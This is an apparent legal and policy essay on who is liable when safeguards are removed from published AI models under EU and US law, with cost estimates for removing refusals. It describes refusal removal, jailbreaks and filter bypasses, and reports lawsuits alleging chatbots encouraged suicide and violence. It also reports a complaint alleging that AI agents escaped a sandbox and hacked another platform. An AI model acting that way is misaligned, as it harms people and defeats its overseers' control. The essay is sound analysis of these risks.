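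The Directive applies less clearly to a bare file of weights than to a finished app. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, name AI systems as an example of software but exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book or source code. A developer could argue that weights are only a table of numbers until someone runs them. An injured person could reply that the weights determine what the running program does, and that the Directive defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible". The reply seems stronger, at least once someone has built the weights into a product.

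The Directive excludes free and open-source software if its makers develop or supply it outside commercial activity. A university or a hobbyist who publishes a model will usually qualify. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service probably will not, because supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. If a business builds a hobbyist's model into an app it sells, the business, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

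### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. Under the Directive, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to what somebody else adds or changes.

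A developer that hosts its model clearly has control over it. A developer that has published the weights can still release a safer version, but it cannot install that version on anyone's computer. The Directive does not hold a manufacturer responsible for a missing update when installation is beyond its control, for example because the owner ignores the update. A developer that has published a repaired version therefore has a good defence against claims about old copies. One that knew of a serious flaw and published no repair would find it harder to argue that it had no control.

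GLM-5.3's MIT licence could cause Z.ai more trouble, because it lets anyone modify the model, and a manufacturer's control includes modifications that it "authorises or consents to". Read literally, this could put every copy stripped of its safeguards within Z.ai's control, so that Z.ai could not blame the modifier for the defect. Under one recital, however, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But that recital deals with components, and a licence to modify is more than a failure to prohibit. A court might ask whether the developer approved the particular change, which would favour a developer whose licence forbids the removal of safeguards.

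### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial under the Directive only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

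Removing refusals increases the risk. Whether the change was unforeseen depends on the developer's risk assessment. If the assessment predicted that people would remove the refusals, the modification may not count as substantial, and whoever made it may avoid becoming a manufacturer. A developer that never considered the possibility would find it easier to pass responsibility to the person who removed them.

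The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted this, and a court could avoid it by relying on a recital that treats a change in the product's risk profile as enough. But a court can use a recital only to interpret an article, not to override it. A company that puts its own name on a product also counts as its manufacturer, so a court could find that a modifier is a manufacturer on that simpler ground.

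Either way, the modifier must be acting commercially. The business that sells access to GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed for $20 a month would qualify if it served European customers. An unpaid enthusiast who uploads a similar copy generally would not, even though that copy may reach far more people.

### Defects, misuse and proof

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The Directive's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and children behaving as children do. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so stating in the documentation that a model may produce harmful content does little to protect its developer from liability.

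Deliberate crime is harder to class as foreseeable use, which one recital describes as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A teenager who asks a homework app a dangerous question behaves lawfully and predictably, while a criminal who removes a model's refusals in order to write ransomware is just as predictable but is breaking the law.

If the product is defective, however, a third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The Directive's example is an attacker who exploits a security vulnerability. A jailbreak resembles such an attack, but the injured person would first have to show that the weakness made the model less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Testers find some jailbreak for nearly every leading model, so the existence of one is unlikely to prove that the model is defective.

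The injured person has the burden of proof, but several rules make it lighter. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

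Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain. Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows this, since states generally may not adopt stricter or looser rules than its own.

### The AI Act's duties and the open-source exemption

The AI Act places responsibility mainly on the "provider", whoever develops a model or has it developed and markets it under their own name. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training.

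Every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also document the model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, and providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements.

The exemption applies only if the licence lets everyone use, change and redistribute the model, so a licence limited to research does not qualify. The provider must also make the weights and information about the model's architecture and use public, and must not charge for the model. A company can meet these conditions and still be acting commercially under the Product Liability Directive, because the two laws use different tests.

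The most capable models get no exemption. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. Its provider must test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can contest the classification, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to lift it, even if a model that could help with a serious attack reliably refuses to do so.

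The guidelines allow a licence to include proportionate terms against dangerous uses, but they also require it to let anyone freely alter the model. A licence that bans removing refusals might therefore disqualify a smaller model from the exemption. A systemic-risk model cannot get the exemption anyway, so its developer could add such a ban and strengthen its position under the Product Liability Directive.

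### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the Commission requires a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

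Removing refusals takes far less. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours on GLM-5.3. If every chip had performed $10^{15}$ operations per second without pause, roughly the top speed of a common data-centre chip, the total would have been

$$2{,}200 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

| Original model | Threshold for the modifier | Multiple of the computation for GLM-5.3 |
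|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | About 420 |
| Other general-purpose model | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | About 4 |

At the same chip speed and $2 an hour, reaching the higher threshold would cost about $1.9 million, compared with the $4,400 Anthropic spent. Neither editing the weights to suppress the refusal direction nor ordinary compression requires any training.

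The amount of computation used to change a model is therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous the change makes it. It is a better measure for new abilities, which usually take a lot of training to acquire, than for abilities that the model already has but that safeguards suppress.

A regulator could still rely on the broader condition and argue that removing the refusals of a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, since the guidelines' one-third figure is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the figure more like a fixed limit, and says that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines also don't determine who pays compensation, because they expressly do not apply to liability law.

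The Commission justifies making large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive changes will affect the risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes. If so, its risk assessment should cover the removal of refusals that takes little compute.

### Fine-tuning attacks in the Code of Practice

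Providers of systemic-risk models can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Providers have to take into account how they release the model. A filter on the provider's server may therefore be an adequate safeguard for a hosted model, but it is unlikely to be enough for one that anyone can download.

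The code sets no threshold for "sufficiently robust" in training steps, cost or success rate. A strict reading might rule out publishing any model that is dangerous without its refusals, since no known training method reliably preserves refusals. A developer could instead argue that the model's abilities are modest enough for the risk to be acceptable even without them. OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss before its release is the kind of evidence that would support this argument.

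Other parts of the code point towards such tests. It lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin in case somebody circumvents or deactivates the safeguards. They must also give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed. DeepSeek's test without filters would not be enough by itself if the refusals were still in place.

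In their code, Samwald and colleagues expect the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risk is too high. Developers cannot recall published weights, so the code's suggestion to withhold them at first and widen access in stages is important. The code requires developers to protect weights from theft only until the weights are public.

### A burn injury and four companies

Suppose that in 2027 a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence to attract customers to its paid service. A second company compresses the model to 4 bits and uploads the copy to an online library under its own name. A German firm downloads it and builds a chemistry homework app without adding a filter. A 14-year-old asks the app how to make an experiment more spectacular. The app answers, and the experiment burns a friend who was only watching.

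In tests for the court case, the original model answers 5% of such requests and the compressed copy answers 60%. A standard filter would have blocked 95% of the dangerous answers. These figures are invented, but earlier tests of small compressed models found equally large drops in refusals.

The German firm is the easiest to hold liable. It made the app, so it is liable for defects in the model inside it. It built the app for children, so it should have expected risky questions, and it left out a filter that would probably have prevented the injury. The pupil's part in the accident does not reduce the friend's claim, although the friend's own negligence could.

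The company that compressed the model will find it hard to deny that compression contributed. Of every 60 requests the copy answers, the original would have answered at most 5, so compression accounts for at least

$$\frac{60-5}{60} \approx 92\%$$

of the dangerous answers. The company could argue that compressing a model is routine and therefore not a substantial modification. But it supplied the copy under its own name, which may make it a manufacturer anyway. It has a better defence in a rule for makers of components, who escape liability if the defect in the finished product is due to that product's design. The company would say that the missing filter was such a design fault. The friend would reply that the copy was already defective before the firm used it. Under the AI Act, the company is not a provider by the one-third indicator, because compression involved almost no training.

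The library that hosts the file faces the least risk of liability. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. The library could be liable under the Directive if it supplied models commercially as a distributor and failed to name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of being asked. An online marketplace faces similar liability only if consumers would reasonably think that the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, was the seller. If the library is based in the EU and itself places models from outside the EU on the market there, it might count as an importer, which is liable alongside the non-EU manufacturer.

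The original developer will say that its refusals worked when it published the model and that another company broke them. The 5% figure supports this defence. The friend's lawyer could answer that most people run such models in compressed form, so refusals that fail under ordinary compression were defective from the start. Much would depend on whether the developer had tested common formats. If it had published a safe 4-bit version of its own, the court would have less reason to blame it for another company's unsafe version.

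If the developer had also neglected its duties under the AI Act, the Commission could fine it. The friend might also use the breach to obtain a presumption that the model was defective, but only if the court accepted that the duties are product safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of injury. This is doubtful for a single burn, because the duties on systemic risk concern large-scale harm.

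If several companies are liable, the friend can claim the full amount from any of them. The German firm might pay €100,000 and then try to recover part of it from the others. The disclaimer of liability in a permissive licence does not affect the friend's claim.

### The same injury with a hosted model

Now suppose the developer never published the weights, and the German firm reaches the model through the developer's API, which the developer filters. In February, researchers publish a simple wording that gets past the filter. The developer reads the report but changes nothing. In April, the pupil copies the wording from a website and receives the dangerous answer.

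| Issue | Developer published the weights | Developer hosted the model |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the model in use | Only the German firm can do it | The developer can do it for everyone |
| Blaming a later change | Possible, unless the licence counts as consent | Not possible for its own software or a missing safety update |
| Scientific knowledge that counts | Probably what experts knew at release | What experts knew while the developer kept control |
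| Records of the conversation | With the German firm, if it kept any | Probably with the developer |

The compressing company and the library are no longer involved, and the developer has lost its best defence. The Directive does not itself oblige manufacturers to supply updates, but a manufacturer that controls a product cannot escape liability if the product is defective because it lacks an update needed for safety. The developer also cannot claim that the flaw was undiscoverable, because it had read about the flaw in February.

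The friend would still have to prove that the filter was defective. No filter catches everything, and a later improvement does not by itself show that the previous version was defective. In June, Anthropic took less than three weeks to replace Fable 5's classifier. The Directive sets no deadline, but a court could use that example to judge whether two months of inaction was reasonable.

The German firm remains liable for its app, but it may be able to recover its payment from the developer. Their contract can divide the cost but cannot limit the friend's claim.

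### Responsibility for foreseeable removal

The first argument for holding developers responsible is that, after GLM-5.3, any developer that publishes a capable model knows somebody will remove the model's refusals. The second is that, before the harm is possible, only the developer can filter the training data, test a version without refusals or decide not to publish.

Unless the developer is liable, victims may have nobody to sue, because modifiers are often anonymous, unpaid or out of reach. The Directive lets member states decide whether to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot find a liable company. Its recitals describe liability without fault as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology, and a developer can insure against those risks more easily than a victim can.

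If a developer sheds most of its liability by giving up control, the law could give developers an incentive to publish a dangerous model rather than host it behind a good filter. A developer that hosted the model would pay for the harm in April because it could have stopped it, but might have avoided paying if it had given up the ability to intervene.

On the other hand, foreseeable misuse does not make a product defective. Defectiveness depends on the safety the public is entitled to expect, and people may not expect a downloadable model to remain safe after someone has deliberately altered it. The person who removes a safeguard chooses to do so, and the Directive's rule on substantial modification is meant to shift responsibility to whoever makes such a change.

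Liability also works best when the manufacturer can reduce the danger. No developer can yet make refusals that a determined modifier cannot remove, so strict liability for their removal would come close to a ban on publishing capable models. Small developers would probably stop publishing first, because they cannot afford the insurance. Europe would lose some of the research and competition that the exemptions for open-source software are meant to protect. A government that wants such a ban for the most dangerous models could impose it openly, with a stated limit, instead of leaving it to unpredictable court cases.

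The arguments for liability are most convincing when safeguards disappear through ordinary use. Compression and harmless fine-tuning are lawful and common, and a developer can test their effects with little effort before release. Holding the developer responsible for refusals that fail when the model is compressed into a popular format would encourage better testing without making publication impossible. But if someone deliberately removes the safeguards to commit a crime, more testing would not have kept the refusals in place. The developer's main decision in that case was whether to publish a model with such abilities at all, and the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risk before release addresses that decision more directly than a claim for damages years later.

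## Liability and release policy in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. People harmed through the use of an AI model sue mostly under state tort law, which sets the rules on compensation for wrongful harm and differs from state to state. No American court appears to have decided who is liable for harm after someone removes the safeguards from a published model. The nearest guidance comes from older cases about machines whose owners removed a safety guard, and from current lawsuits over chatbots. In both, much depends on whether the maker still controlled the safeguard.

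### Negligence and defective design

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. Courts sometimes explain carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. In a slightly expanded form, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

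$$B < \Delta P \cdot L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $L$ is the size of the loss and $\Delta P$ is how much the precaution lowers the chance of that loss. Suppose a filter costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million injury from 3% to 1%. It prevents an expected $400,000 of harm a year, so a developer that hosts the model should install it. If the developer instead publishes the weights and offers the filter as a separate download, people planning harm will leave it out. The chance might then fall only to 2.9%, so the filter would prevent just $20,000 of expected harm, and the developer would have to take any useful precautions before release.

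Following common industry practice helps a company's defence, but a court can still find that the company acted unreasonably. If a developer publishes a safety policy and then ignores it, an injured person can use that as evidence against the developer.

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. In many states, the injured person must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that was practical at the time. In California, it can be enough to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, the injured person can show that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

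The alternative design for a hosted chatbot may be a filter that the developer or a competitor already uses. A published model needs an alternative that still works after people download and modify the model. Training meant to make refusals permanent has mostly failed in outside tests, so it would be a weak candidate. Filtering the training data is a better candidate for biology, where it was effective and took little compute in *Deep Ignorance*, but nobody has shown that it works for hacking. Someone harmed through the biological knowledge of a model whose safeguards were removed might therefore have a stronger design claim than the victim of a cyberattack.

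### A guard that someone else removed

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to suit its production process, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because the machine was safe when it left the manufacturer's control and the employer had substantially altered it. The judges did not think it mattered whether the manufacturer could foresee the change, since the employer had deliberately bypassed a safety feature.

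The same court later limited this rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift had a detachable overhead guard, and the court let the injured worker argue that the manufacturer had deliberately built it for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard even when it is not liable for the design.

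A classifier that a developer publishes alongside its model resembles the forklift's detachable guard, because the model runs without it. Trained-in refusals are more like the gate in *Robinson*, which somebody had to cut. A New York court that followed this comparison would probably reject a design claim against a developer if a criminal had removed the model's refusals. *Robinson* applies less clearly when compression accidentally weakens the refusals, because nobody set out to bypass them. A warning would also be useful in that case, since a business that compresses a model in good faith can test the copy or choose another format.

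California gives manufacturers less protection. An alteration relieves them of liability only if it was so extraordinary that they could not reasonably have foreseen it. After GLM-5.3, a developer would struggle to argue that the removal of refusals was unforeseeable. The injured person would still have to show that the original design was defective and contributed to the harm.

### A criminal between developer and victim

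A crime committed by someone else can break the legal link between a company's carelessness and an injury, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant. Similarly, if publishing a model was careless because criminals would use it for attacks, the company can't easily defend itself by pointing out that a criminal carried out the attack.

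But the victim's claim may fail earlier, on the question of duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers did not owe shooting victims a duty of care in marketing and distributing guns, because the connection between them was too remote. The court gave weight to whether a company's relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim put it in the best position to prevent the harm. A company that hosts a model can read conversations and close accounts, while the developer of a downloaded model usually doesn't know who is using it.

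The table applies these rules to the same injury in three situations.

| What happened to the safeguard | Who controlled it at the time | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model's filter had a known gap | Developer | Strong claim if the developer had time to repair it | Strong claim if a better filter was practical |
| Refusals failed after ordinary compression | Whoever ran the compressed copy | Depends on whether the developer tested common formats or warned about them | Depends on whether a sturdier model was practical |
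| A criminal deliberately removed the refusals | The criminal | Depends on whether publishing the model was itself careless | Weak in New York; possible in California if the original design was defective |

### What courts have decided about chatbots

The most important ruling so far came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed product liability claims over the app's design, including its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas it expressed. She also allowed claims against Google as an alleged component supplier, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Judges assume so early in a case that the allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties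 agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, concerns a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents argue that a safer design was available. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI used blocking technology for requests involving copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to call such blocking impractical, though it could still argue that blocking a distressed user is also harmful.

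OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told ThePrint that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

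In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Coordination lets one court manage similar lawsuits together and is not a judgment on their merits. A June complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), adds a claim of "negligent undertaking" to the usual claims about design and warnings. Under this doctrine, a company that takes on a protective task can be liable for performing it carelessly, even if it had no duty to take it on. The claim fits a developer that promises to watch for dangerous conversations and then does so badly.

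Other suits concern violence by users. A woman suing in federal court in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a November suit covered in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a plan to kill him.

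All these chatbots ran on company servers, so the defendants cannot blame a modifier for removing a safeguard. They dispute duty and causation instead.

A suit filed in San Francisco on 12 November asks for a court order rather than damages. Platkin LLP brought the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) for Public Citizen and three other groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies. The complaint alleges, among other things, that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform. An order could restrict what these companies do with the models they hold, but it could not fix copies that others have already downloaded.

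### State laws on the largest models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

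Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under SB 53, so open-weight developers have the same duties as others. But the law does not require safeguards that still work after someone downloads the weights. It also leaves out almost everyone who alters a model, because it covers only those who use $10^{26}$ operations themselves. Anthropic needed fewer than $10^{22}$ operations to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, according to the estimate in the previous section.

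New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Injured people can't sue for damages under either law, though the published frameworks could help them show in a negligence case what a developer had promised to do.

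An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers responsible for altered copies of their models. A copy fine-tuned with less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations would still have counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor the derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took less than 0.03% of that number of operations. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not other copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

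### Federal orders and proposals

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of AI models. The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

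Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate must fear such measures. In October the administration had still not published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

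Congress is considering several approaches:

- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those under state law, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that it would suspend state rules on developing frontier models for three years but leave product liability to the states.
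- The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* shows that a deployer who substantially modifies a system would count as its developer.

Under the second proposal, Congress could suspend much of SB 53 while lawsuits like *Raine* continued. The third proposal would cover a business that removes a model's refusals and sells the result, but someone who uploaded such a model anonymously would still be hard to find and sue.

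Members of both parties published another outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In October, a House Democrat had proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, wants states to go further. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause, without proof of a defect. Developers would remain responsible even after publishing a model's weights. The institute argues that individual victims and deployers cannot absorb or insure such losses. However, the bill would do little about smaller harms, and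 an insurer might refuse to cover a model that its developer can no longer repair.

### Policies and the people who can carry them out

Liability usually applies after harm occurs, so governments are also debating whether to restrict release or access beforehand. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. It is also useful to check whether the other policies under debate act at the right chokepoints.

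| Policy | Who still has control | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on a hosted model | The developer, over every request | Abilities already copied into other models |
| Export controls on unpublished weights | The developer, until publication or theft | Foreign models and public copies |
| Limits on using Chinese models | The agency or business choosing a model | Criminals and most users abroad |
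| Duties on hosting platforms | The platform, over files and services on its servers | Private copies and uncooperative foreign hosts |
| Funding for safer open models | The developer, before release | People who choose a less safe model |

### Export controls on access and on weights

American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, which avoids the usual public consultation, according to Lawfare. The Commerce Department used such a letter in June.

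It is unclear whether these rules properly apply to a hosted model. Harvard Law Review asks whether a developer exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. The weights stay on American servers, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

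The administration's best argument for such controls is speed. Its June order took both models offline within hours, though defenders and ordinary customers lost access too. A July commentary in Lawfare also criticizes two assumptions behind American policy, including the belief that denying rivals the best models will keep the United States ahead. That criticism is strongest when a comparable open model is already available, and weaker when the closed model is still months ahead.

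A Biden administration rule briefly placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that it exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Like DeepSeek's tiers, the second exemption depended on competitors' releases, so each stronger open model would have freed more closed models from control. The Commerce Department does not currently enforce the rule.

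A stricter rule could require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights. It would apply while the developer still had the only copy, but the developer would then have to check who was downloading the weights. An essay in Just Security objects that this would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Licensing may also face a constitutional obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. An American export licence also would not have kept GLM-5.3 off American computers, because the model came from China.

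### Chinese models and the platforms that host them

By mid-October the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to the foreign firms it names. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases and support for American alternatives. A September bill, covered in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

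Supporters of restrictions worry about dependence as well as misuse. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the spread of the free models to the Chinese company Huawei's expansion in telecommunications, because developers give away the weights to sell related products. She also reports a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and a letter from more than 230 companies opposing broad limits. A purchasing ban can protect an agency from a model it distrusts, but it doesn't stop an attacker from downloading the same model.

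MacCarthy makes the fullest case for enforcing safety rules through platforms. He opposes a general ban on open models, but wants the government to test them the same way as closed ones and outlaw those that fail. Most people download weights from a library such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach these companies. He accepts that some people would still find banned models, and compares this with gun control and laws against child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some offenders evade them.

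Critics reply that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding companies and researchers. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement such a ban. MacCarthy answers that the real gap is foreign hosts, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on closing it. He is right that a ban could be useful without stopping everyone, since it would still hinder less skilled attackers. He also replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning or distillation. That is less convincing, because a company that hosts a fine-tuned model can still filter its answers.

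Platforms also differ in how much they can monitor and control. A model library can remove a model advertised for cyberattacks but cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies. A company that runs the model for customers can add filters, keep records and suspend accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that firms providing access to models are often the best positioned to act. Requiring these firms to maintain working filters would cover many users and preserve open publication, although people who run models on their own hardware could avoid the filters.

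Congress would probably have to define such a duty. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It remains unsettled whether the law protects a library that distributes somebody else's weights, and it may apply differently to running a model to generate new answers.

### Paying for safer open models

Some opponents of a ban want the government to fund American open models. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, and that shutting down American open-weight work would push other countries towards Chinese models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues on safety grounds that the United States, with more computing power and a strong safety research community,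 could develop better safeguards for open models and spread them by releasing models people want to use. It would also have more credibility in negotiations with China if its own companies had to follow the rules it proposed.

Hedlin suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. He also wants some federal agencies to prefer secure American open models when they buy AI, and leading closed developers to consider selling distillation rights, which would let American open-weight developers train on the closed models' answers.

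The money would reach developers while they can still change the model, and a buyer can require tests that the market does not require. But the government would have to decide what counts as safe. If it tested only whether the official copy refused harmful requests, it could pay billions for refusals that cost about $1,200 to remove. A better contract would pay for filtered training data, refusals that survive common compression formats, and outside tests after adversarial fine-tuning.

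Distillation rights could also pass on dangerous abilities without the classifiers that guard them, unless the seller left hazardous subjects out of the answers it supplied. *Truth on the Market* answers a critic who objects to open weights in general, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Public money could replace some of that investment, but by Hedlin's own figure this would be expensive.
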